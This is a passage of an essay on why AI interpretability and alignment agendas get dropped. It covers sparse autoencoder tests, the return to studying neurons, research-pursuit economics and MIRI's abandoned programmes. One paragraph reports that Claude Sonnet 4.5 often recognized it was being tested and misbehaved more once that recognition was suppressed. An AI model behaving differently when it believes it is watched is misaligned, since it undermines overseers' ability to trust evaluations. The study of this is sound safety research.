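| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison shows that a good score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing, because every baseline left part of the SAE free to learn. In one, the dictionary entries could move away from their random starting directions until the cosine similarity fell to 0.8, which is enough for a component 0.6 times an entry's length to point in a learned direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that SAEs, among other methods, can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. It compares this to a brain-imaging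 study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

### What was refuted and what was left open

The comparison claim fared worst. When people know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, linear probes usually work better than existing SAEs and need less compute. SAEs are still better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they have helped researchers discover that a language model has an internal signal for whether it recognizes the person or place it is asked about.

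The method claim is false for several designs, at least on artificial data with known features, where three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features. For learned dictionaries in general, the claim is weaker than before but not shown to be false, because TopK's success in the easiest case shows that training for accuracy and sparsity can work under some conditions. Smith and colleagues also thought that Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training, had made substantial progress on two known defects.

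None of these tests settled whether a model has a definite set of features. Smith and colleagues said they were unsure that "true concepts" existed, and the artificial data could not help, because Korznikov and colleagues had put the features there themselves. Sufficiency also remained largely untested, because nobody had a complete dictionary to test. There is some reason to doubt it, since harmful intent may not be built from a few simple concepts.

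Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs would probably not transform interpretability soon and plausibly never would. They cut back their research on improving SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not call SAEs useless or commit to abandoning them, and they said they might return if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They were reluctant to predict which flaws would remain, because "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". The negative result about what existing SAEs were good for was therefore fairly clear, but the reason for it remained an open question.

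### The turn away from complete reverse-engineering

In December 2025 the same team gave up a much larger ambition, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely by working out the whole procedure that turns a network's input into its output. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team said it would instead work on nearer problems in AI safety and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can study yet. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are approaching the goal.

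Their leading example came from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour. They found none, but the model had often recognized that it was being tested. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although researchers had hoped that SAEs would supply cleaner directions for such purposes.

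The team had mixed reasons for the wider turn. It was disappointed with progress, its own and that of others. Dictionary methods still left large errors, which showed no sign of disappearing, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes it hard to learn what that part does. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued work that would help if AI matched human abilities within two to five. It maintained that frequent feedback would be worth having even if there were twenty years left, but conceded that someone confident of very long timelines would not share all its urgency. It thought the strongest argument was that the new approach looked more useful.

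The disappointment was real, but no experiment had shown that complete reverse-engineering was impossible, and Google DeepMind said it could not rule out success with more time and investment. The SAE test had a stated prediction that could fail, whereas the decision on reverse-engineering rested mainly on the schedule and comparison claims and on a view about how research makes progress. Asked whether this was just giving up, the team answered "Maybe?" and agreed that, strictly speaking, it was giving up complete reverse-engineering, but added that it did not need complete understanding to make AI safer.

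Richard Ngo, the main critic in the discussion that followed, objected to how the team chose its problems. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. He also complained, mainly about other parts of AI safety, that people seemed to have given up on understanding intelligence. He wrote that an older generation at least knew what it had given up, but newcomers might abandon the goal without ever learning what it was.

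The team had already conceded that undirected curiosity might well produce the largest breakthroughs and that some researchers should follow it, but expected too many to do so because they enjoy it. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the SAE test, replied to Ngo that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo doubted that the effects of incremental work would reliably be good. They were arguing about what to pursue and offered no evidence on whether anyone could completely reverse-engineer a network.

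There was also disagreement about proxy tasks. One participant pointed out that a method may work on current models only because they are not clever enough to notice it, so its success could be misleading about later models. Google DeepMind accepted that a proxy can diverge from the goal and recommended checking for this regularly. It considered measures such as reconstruction error more dangerous, because nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. Researchers with the ambitious goal, who like Gao treat better reconstruction as progress, can reply that a dictionary may have little practical use until it is nearly complete. If so, poor results on practical tasks before then are weak evidence about whether the goal can be reached, but it is also hard to see what would persuade these researchers to stop.

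Another participant questioned the deadline, writing that if there was too little time to do the work properly, researchers should try to secure more. A long-standing sceptic of the field took the team's change of direction as confirmation of their doubts and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". This goes further than the team's reasons support, since progress would also be slow if complete reverse-engineering were possible but very hard.

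A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift away from fully decomposing networks towards work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included growing demand for interpretability, as models had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation. Models could also increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output revealed less.

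### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable. In 2026 several groups went back and checked.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Their main task was grammatical agreement, such as preferring "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For a circuit to count as good, the model should still prefer the right verb when everything outside the circuit is fixed at average values, and should lose that preference when the circuit itself is fixed in this way.

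Earlier comparisons had found that circuits made of SAE entries were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices of method. Previous researchers had looked at the output of a block of neurons, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of how much each neuron mattered, and a circuit of about 200 neurons then passed both checks almost perfectly. These results are strong evidence that the earlier comparison was unfair, although the main ones come from one kind of grammatical task.

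Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader argument in October 2026. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread its representation of a car across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network used that combination. Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's architecture while keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in its messy last layer became easy to interpret.

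Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. In many neurons that appeared to do several jobs, the jobs looked like gradual extensions of one idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

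Reactions were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Cammarata's colleagues followed up with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They began with three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless: they might have had no identifiable role, responded strongly to too many different things, or been impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their behaviour. In the model they studied, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons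 were enough to distinguish passages a neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. But they also found that some neurons do mix unrelated roles.

The sparsity result may not hold as well in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept at each step fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons was about twenty times higher in the largest model, so anyone trying to follow its computation would have more of them to examine.

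The most direct reply to the old objections came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They answered the objection that representations change from layer to layer by reporting that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. A model does usually spread a fact over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

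The earlier case against neurons counted against the simple idea that every neuron responds to one recognizable kind of input. The observations were largely sound, since the neuron in InceptionV1 did respond to both cats and cars. But to conclude that neurons were the wrong thing to study, researchers also had to assume that a neuron's inputs reveal its function, that they were measuring in the right place, and that their tools and networks were good enough. The work of 2026 challenged each of these assumptions. Leaving neurons may still have been a sensible decision about what to pursue, because some of the newer methods, such as AI agents that write and test descriptions of neurons, did not exist then, but it was a mistake to treat neurons as unreadable in principle.

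Unlike the 2025 probing test, these results also call into question how much SAEs are needed. Researchers built SAEs to undo superposition, and if most neurons have one main job, there is less to undo than they thought. Neurons do not do well on every task, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had lost a very similar comparison. Such a loss is a good reason to use the trained classifier for that job, but much weaker evidence about whether neurons or dictionary entries are the right units for understanding a model.

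## How an agenda comes to be judged too slow, unfundable or unattractive

Researchers who abandon an agenda as intractable, as Google DeepMind's team did with complete reverse-engineering, are usually judging what more work would achieve and what resources it would take.

### Research as an investment

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce treated the choice of research projects as an economic problem in a note published in 1879. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes the note as an economic model of project selection and thinks it could be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

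Peirce started from the premise that hypotheses are plentiful and testing them takes a lot of work. In a passage from 1901, reprinted as *C.S. Peirce • The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), he wrote that disproving a single hypothesis quite often takes the whole working lives of several able people. He advised testing simple hypotheses first, partly because their consequences are easy to work out and compare with observation, so the wrong ones take less work to eliminate. A complicated hypothesis may therefore go untested for decades only because testing it would take too much work.

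Peirce also explained why scientists might leave an agenda that is going well. In *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), another extract from his writings, he observed that as knowledge of a subject grows fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. His rule was to begin with the study that gives the best return for its cost, continue until starting another would give an equal return, and then pursue both at rates that keep their returns equal. Someone who follows this rule may leave a topic while accepting all its findings.

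In Duerr and Fischer's framework, which builds on Peirce, the expected gain from a project depends on how valuable its possible results are and how likely it is to reach them. Evaluators weigh this gain against the time, effort and materials the project requires. Their judgment can be absolute (whether the gain justifies the resources) or comparative (whether another project offers a better balance). Comparison is easy when two projects require the same resources or promise the same gain, but most differ in both. An agenda can justify its resources and still compare poorly with every alternative.

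Duerr and Fischer measure the gains from pursuing a theory by the qualities it might turn out to have, such as explaining a lot or connecting separate fields. They weigh these gains against the effort required, which is mostly mental. A simple idea, or one close to established science, takes less effort to pursue because researchers can borrow methods and results. An unfamiliar agenda is therefore at a disadvantage even if nothing is wrong with it.

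### Can anyone estimate promise?

In *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022), the philosopher Jamie Shaw follows Feyerabend in arguing that nobody can reliably tell in advance what is worth pursuing. People judge a new idea by how well it fits what they already know, and by that standard Galileo's work looked unpromising. The research may also overturn the standard people used to judge it. They would then have to judge the idea by what they know after the research is over, so they could recognize its promise only in retrospect.

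The same essay replies that funders need not predict results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but physicists can estimate whether a planned experiment has a good chance of answering the question. The essay recommends testing any rule for choosing projects against several possible futures of science, including some with upheavals. For example, a rule that always favours existing programmes would leave scientists unprepared for a crisis in those programmes. *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) also proposes building such scenarios. The reply works well for fusion, where physicists know what an answer would look like. It helps less with an agenda that still lacks its basic concepts, because nobody can yet describe an experiment that would answer its question.

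*Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction* (Shaw, 2022) argues that short-term predictions are much safer than long-term ones. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen that the new atomic physics would lead to better street lamps. But engineers can sensibly discuss whether a cost-effective battery for commercial aircraft is possible within five years, because they already know the safety rules, the materials and how batteries are currently built. In what Shaw calls a rough survey of the evidence, scientists' ability to predict research fell sharply beyond about five years. So a researcher who expects a deadline in three years is comparing projects over the period when forecasts are most reliable, while an estimate that an agenda needs thirty years is largely a guess.

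### A formula for work under a deadline

For an agenda that has to succeed by a certain date, a simple version of the economic view is

priority = P(sound) × P(finishes in time, if sound) × value ÷ cost

An agenda is sound here if its claims about existence, method and sufficiency are true. Duerr and Fischer doubt that such judgments usually reduce to a calculation, and the numbers below are invented, but the formula makes it clear what a deadline changes. Suppose that two agendas have equal value and equal cost:

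| Agenda and deadline | Chance it is sound | Chance it finishes in time, if sound | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, five years | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B, five years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| A, twenty years | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B, twenty years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

With five years to go, B is more than three times as good a choice as A, even though A is three times as likely to be sound. With twenty years, A is more than twice as good as B, without any new evidence about either agenda's claims.

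Different pairs of probabilities can give the same product. An agenda with a 5% chance of being sound and a 60% chance of finishing in time would also score 0.03. An outsider who learns only that researchers dropped an agenda with that score cannot tell whether they mainly doubted that it was sound or that it would finish in time.

The formula leaves out partial results and what people can learn from a failure. It also applies to the next bit of work, not to a field's whole effort. The hundredth researcher on B may add much less than the second researcher on A, so a field that follows Peirce's rule could reasonably support both, even under a short deadline.

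### Too slow

Whether an agenda is judged too slow depends on how much progress it has made, how much work remains, and when the deadline will come. Often the researchers make this judgment, as MIRI's researchers did about their foundational work. Only the progress so far has much bearing on whether the agenda is sound. Unsound agendas tend to produce little, but so do sound ones that are difficult or understaffed.

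Laudan proposed measuring an idea's promise by how fast it has recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that this measure would have ruled out general relativity for about thirty years. Physicists worked on the theory intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s. The theory then stagnated outside mainstream physics until the mid-to-late 1950s, when it recovered as the number of researchers and their output grew. The theory was as good as ever during the slow period, but most physicists were working on other things.

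Progress per researcher per year would be a fairer measure, although it can also mislead if a group is too small to have all the skills it needs. Not every project speeds up when more people join. Shaw gives the example of a study that had to follow humanitarian migrants for five years to learn how they settle in Australia. A funder with a three-year deadline would have had to reject it, however good the design was.

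### Too hard to fund

Funders judge an agenda from written proposals, the applicants' records and reviewers' opinions, then compare it with the other work they could pay for. A refusal may be evidence that the agenda is unsound, because an expert reviewer may have found a flaw that the applicants missed. But reviewers are not very consistent. *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw 2018) discusses attempts to improve peer review by identifying biases, such as the higher marks given by reviewers whom the applicant, rather than the funding agency, nominated. Even with such improvements, reliability, which measures whether reviewers agree and not whether they are right, reached only 0.47, while researchers usually expect a measure of this kind to reach 0.8 or 0.9.

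When peer reviewers refuse to fund a project, the refusal is some evidence about the quality of the idea, but an outsider needs to see their reasons to know whether they doubted the idea, the applicants or the budget. If funds were distributed by lottery, as Shaw proposes, a refusal would not be evidence about the idea's quality.

Funders also have different needs. Shaw considers research on where people displaced by climate change could settle. Sri Lanka's science ministry had little money, its researchers lacked ready access to the supercomputers that the models needed, and the country faced more pressing problems such as food shortages and coastal flooding. Sri Lanka was also more likely to lose people to other countries than to receive them. The same research could be urgent for a funder in Germany or the United States. A refusal by the Sri Lankan ministry would therefore be no reason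 to doubt the models.

### Too few people

Nobody has to decide that an agenda is unattractive for it to be abandoned. Students choose other topics, members take other jobs, and after a few years no group is left. The evidence that an agenda is unattractive is who joins and who leaves. Each of these people judges the agenda separately, often without having studied it closely.

When clever newcomers look into an agenda and walk away, some may have seen a flaw in it. Their leaving is a warning, particularly if several of them give the same technical reason. But people also avoid work that produces results that are hard to interpret, takes years of training or offers poor career prospects. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made the word "paradigm" famous, thought that an established framework attracts and keeps people for similar reasons. In Shaw's summary of Kuhn's account, students with a good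 textbook can contribute sooner than if they had to learn the field's foundations, and past successes give them some assurance that their problems have solutions. A young agenda lacks both advantages, even if it is sound.

String theory drew one of the largest communities in theoretical physics, although no direct test of it is in prospect. The physicist Lee Smolin argues that groupthink and the wish for a career and standing kept people working on it. Cabrera discusses this explanation in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, and thinks much of the controversy comes from confusing reasons to work on string theory with reasons to believe it. The hope of uniting gravity with the other forces makes the theory attractive to work on, whether or not it is true. On either explanation, the number of string theorists is poor evidence that the theory is true,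 and a lack of recruits is similarly weak evidence against an agenda.

In AI alignment, for example, the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague spent much of its first retreat, in early 2023, on ideas for making language models more capable, according to one of its members. The group discussed giving models a space to write down their thinking, building software around them, and why they would be weak at acting as agents. It saw these ideas as easy ways to improve capabilities, so it did not write them up. It went on to study the theory of agents composed of other agents.

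The member thought that ACS might have grown and made its people richer and better known if it had pursued the capability ideas. Instead, the group "had trouble retaining people and getting funding". The member later added that this applied mostly to 2023–25, and that funding had increased since 2026 and the group was growing reasonably fast.

This is one insider's account, and nobody can check what the other version of ACS would have achieved. The member was also using it to argue that people get almost no credit for work they decide not to do. Still, the member blamed the difficult years on incentives rather than a fault in the theory. If ACS had closed in 2025, an outsider might easily have concluded that the theory had failed.

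Others in the same discussion disagreed about who gets respect in the field. One participant complained that early employees of AI companies get far more respect than people at MIRI. Another replied that in their circle, having worked on capabilities at such a company counted seriously against someone. A third thought that one MIRI researcher was less prominent mainly because the work was so technical. The less popular research could be right under any of these explanations.

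The three grounds also reinforce one another. If a group loses half its members, its work slows down, and slow work makes the next grant harder to get. Without the grant there are fewer jobs, so fewer students join. An early doubt about an agenda, even a mistaken one, can therefore cause the poor record that later seems to justify it. In the formula, the chance of finishing in time depends partly on what other people decide to do. Agenda A may have only a 5% chance of finishing within five years because everybody expects it to fail and works on B.

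### Must researchers drop slow work?

Some people think researchers have a duty to stop work that is too slow to meet a deadline. Shaw sets three conditions for calling research urgent: the staff, equipment and institutions must be available, the knowledge must be obtainable by the deadline, and there must be a moral reason to need it by then. When one project meets all three and another cannot, other people may die because of the time spent on the slower one. Shaw mentions activists who demanded changes to clinical trials of AIDS treatments. Researchers wanted trials free of confounding factors, but most patients had other illnesses, so the results offered them little immediate help. Some activists argued that researchers had a moral responsibility to accept less reliable results and provide treatments sooner.

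In AI alignment, the argument over slow work is largely about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, decisions and agents are. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued for continuing this research even if powerful AI was close. Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably reduce its usefulness by a factor of ten. It also takes time away from testing and monitoring current systems, and from policy work. Charbel-Raphaël also asked how anyone could be sure that the theory was heading in the right direction, and suspected that people who had spent years on it were looking for reasons to carry on.

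The factor of ten is a personal estimate, but it is not extreme. In the example above, moving the deadline from twenty years to five divides the value of agenda A by twelve, while B loses less than half its value. It is fair to suspect motivated reasoning, but the same suspicion applies equally to people who would find the faster work more enjoyable or better paid.

The simplest reply is that nobody knows the deadline. David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's essay, complained that people treat the outcome they think most likely as if it were certain, and so undervalue research that would matter a lot in other cases. Suppose someone gives a five-year deadline a 70% chance and a twenty-year deadline a 30% chance. Agenda A then scores 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.13, and B scores about 0.12. A scores slightly higher even though this person thinks the short deadline is more than twice as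 likely. B scores higher only if the probability of the short deadline exceeds about 74%.

That calculation assumes that success is worth the same in both cases. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publishers call a rough research note, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much difference one's work could make if it came true. Some people believe that work matters more if time is short. If success under the five-year deadline were worth twice as much, B would take the lead at a probability of about 59%. The note argues that this belief overlooks major opposing considerations, so success under the short deadline could instead be worth less.

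The calculation also assumes that A cannot be postponed without loss. If researchers could spend five years on B and then take up A where they left it, if there was still time, they should begin with B. Slow theoretical work often can't be postponed this way, because it depends on a few people with years of training. Collecting some kinds of data is even harder to postpone. One of Nesov's commenters compared alignment with research on ageing, where scientists who want to know how people change over decades have to start taking measurements decades in advance.

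Nesov's own argument holds even if the timeline is short. Future AI systems could take over a half-finished agenda, and they would do better with a clear account of the problem than with nothing. On this view, researchers should make as much partial progress as they can before then, especially on questions that humans would need decades to answer. In the example, A overtakes B under the five-year deadline if AI assistance raises A's chance of finishing in time from 5% to more than about 17%.

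AI systems might not continue the work. Nikola Jurkovic argued that they will work on an agenda only if the people directing them, or the systems themselves, choose it, so an agenda that AI companies do not respect may never be taken up. John Wentworth disagreed, because researchers outside the companies can use publicly available models for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power and would probably use much more of it for their own research. Others doubted that anyone could trust the AI systems doing the work, which is a particular problem for theory that humans find hard to check.

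Hurrying has drawbacks too. Stojanovic (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in urgent research*, finds that sustainability science, another field under time pressure, has plenty of dubious methods and aims. If the rush to finish B lowers the quality of the work, B is less likely to be sound than its supporters think.

Both sides could accept the formula but disagree about how likely a short deadline is and whether AI systems would finish what people leave undone. A researcher who is confident that the deadline is five years away and doubts that AI would continue the work should leave A, even without knowing whether A was right. A field with hundreds of researchers has less reason to abandon A completely, because keeping three people on it would take only a small share of its researchers.

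## MIRI's foundational research, an agenda stopped under a deadline

MIRI, which published the quantilizer proposal, has twice pulled back from technical research, each time partly because it expected results to come too late. In December 2020 its leaders stopped concentrating on a largely unpublished programme they had begun in 2017. In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with the team behind Agent Foundations, an older and mostly public programme.

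MIRI had already given up one agenda, for a different kind of reason. According to MIRI's strategy update (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Although nobody ran an experiment, this was close to a refutation, because Yudkowsky had stopped believing a claim that the plan depended on. More time or money would not have made the plan sound.

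### Two programmes

Agent Foundations became MIRI's main research in 2013. Its researchers wanted to know what good reasoning and good decisions would consist of for an AI system, leaving aside how to build one efficiently. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. MIRI called this "highly reliable agent design". Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed its main topics in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). They can be put as questions:

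- Epistemology: how should a system learn about a world that contains the system itself?
- Decision theory: how should it choose when others can predict its choice, or when copies of it face the same choice?
- Logical uncertainty: what probability should it give a mathematical claim that it has no time to check, such as that the trillionth digit of π is 7?
- Vingean reflection: how can it trust a system with more computing power than its own, whose reasoning it cannot simulate?

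One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, concerns the third question. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no trader who computes bets quickly can make unlimited money at limited risk.

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of this research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect engineers to use the results directly. Soares compared deconfusion to what happened with infinity. Even the best mathematicians in 1700 had muddled thoughts about it, but students can now think about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "alignment" before anyone built a dangerous system.

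In its 2017 programme, MIRI tried to resolve the same confusions by different means. Developers usually build AI systems by gradient descent, which changes a neural network's many numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. This produces capable systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI looked for an entirely new basis for optimization, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also tried to work out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to put deeper alignment problems into software than anyone had before.

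Agent Foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares thought good engineers could speed up the new work. Much of that work was writing programs to test the researchers' intuitions. Benya Fallenstein had started a precursor to it about three years earlier, which had kept raising promising questions. "None of us expect this research to die soon," Soares wrote.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares feared that a real understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Researchers had also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider the consequences of sharing each idea. Soares expected the policy to speed up the work overall, but conceded that MIRI would get less feedback and find it harder to attract researchers and donors.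 In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris could say little about the work beyond that it involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things.

### The statement of December 2020

By the end of 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) announced a change of course and quoted Soares's explanation that the project had "largely failed". Soares defined this to mean that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus.

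Soares did not know whether the research had failed because of MIRI's poor execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Hope faded partly because the work seemed too slow, given how soon powerful AI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. Soares wrote that the field was working under a deadline, so a group making slow enough progress would do better to give up and look for something with a real chance.

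In Laudan's terms, this is a decision about pursuit. Soares defined failure by what MIRI's leaders were willing to work on, and left open whether the theory was true. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, some explored different ideas, and some left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them.

MIRI also had no successful rival approach to switch to. Google DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders after a simpler method outperformed them, but MIRI's leaders remained as pessimistic about other people's alignment proposals as before. They had no replacement ready and described themselves as regrouping, so the alternative to continuing was to search for a better plan that they might not find. Such a search can still be the better choice if the present plan is nearly hopeless, but its value is hard to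 estimate, and Soares did not try to quantify it.

Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its own estimate of $6.8 million, mostly because it moved staff and took precautions during the pandemic. By December it had received about $6.4 million, roughly a million less than it spent, with $4.38 million coming from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. But it expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, and it decided not to hold its usual kind of winter fundraiser because it had already received strong support and wanted firmer plans before asking for more. An organization that had dropped its main project for lack of money would be unlikely to forgo a fundraiser for those reasons.

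### How the explanation got shorter

MIRI's 2024 strategy update quoted only part of Soares's explanation. It kept his words about the project having largely failed and about the loss of hope, then used an ellipsis to skip to the search for new plans. The omitted passage contains the three possible causes and the remark about slow progress, so without it a reader could easily think that MIRI had found the idea to be wrong.

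A MIRI staff member, answering a question online, wrote that MIRI committed fully to the 2017 directions and concluded in late 2020 that they were "progressing too slowly to still have significant hope", though perhaps a tiny scrap of hope remained. This summary keeps the deadline but leaves out something else, the possibility that the theory was flawed or that MIRI carried it out badly. It suggests that the idea was sound and only needed more years than were left.

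Someone deciding whether to resume the work would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions, though neither is false and a short forum answer cannot include everything. Some years later, another employee, speaking personally, described what was apparently the same effort and dated it to 2020 and 2021. The employee called it the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

### Parting with the Agent Foundations team

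Agent Foundations had continued alongside the newer programme and produced MIRI's most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a model of agency that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases in which the reasoner may have no hypothesis that is exactly right. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale, but did not try to enlarge the Agent Foundations team.

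In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had predicted. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of task, would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, including one researcher's estimate of 52.

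Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

A commenter outside MIRI thought its pessimism went beyond the evidence. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein, in one year, showed they did not need it. So slow progress by a few like-minded people might be weak evidence of how soon someone with different ideas could succeed. This is a fair objection to confident pessimism, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough within nine years.

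In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced quickly, Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity provides a legal home and handles donations. They decided that parting made the most sense, but did not explain why they rejected sponsorship, which would have let donors fund the work separately.

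Some readers found this puzzling because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development. One of them pointed out that the benefit of a halt is that it gives people time for work such as this research. In terms of the earlier example, a halt would turn a five-year deadline into a twenty-year one, which favours slow theoretical agendas. A MIRI staff member replied that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member was glad it existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

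The reply suggests that the deadline was not the whole reason. According to the January update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. On that view, Agent Foundations would be a poor use of effort even with several extra decades, because the problem is too hard for the people now working on it. This is still a judgement of intractability, but it is based on the researchers' ability rather than the time available.

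### What happened to the researchers

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) after a little over a month without a job. Discussing the decision, applying for grants and looking for work had taken up much of the year's research time. Demski had not found funding, and set up a page where supporters could pay for the research directly.

People inside and outside MIRI had advised carrying on, and Demski's main subject remained "tiling agents", the study of when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. The difficulty is that a system building a more intelligent successor cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to decide whether to trust it based on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

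Other supporters tried to set up a new organization for the team. One of them first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems could later help with it, but concluded after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying in an organization with little hope in their work. This led to AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. AFFINE received relatively little money, and it seemed the researchers would still have to apply separately.

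MIRI's judgement that the work was too slow therefore slowed it further, at least for a time. But Richard Ngo, who had criticized Google DeepMind's turn away from complete reverse-engineering, took up Agent Foundations around the time MIRI gave it up.

### Outside judgements of the theory

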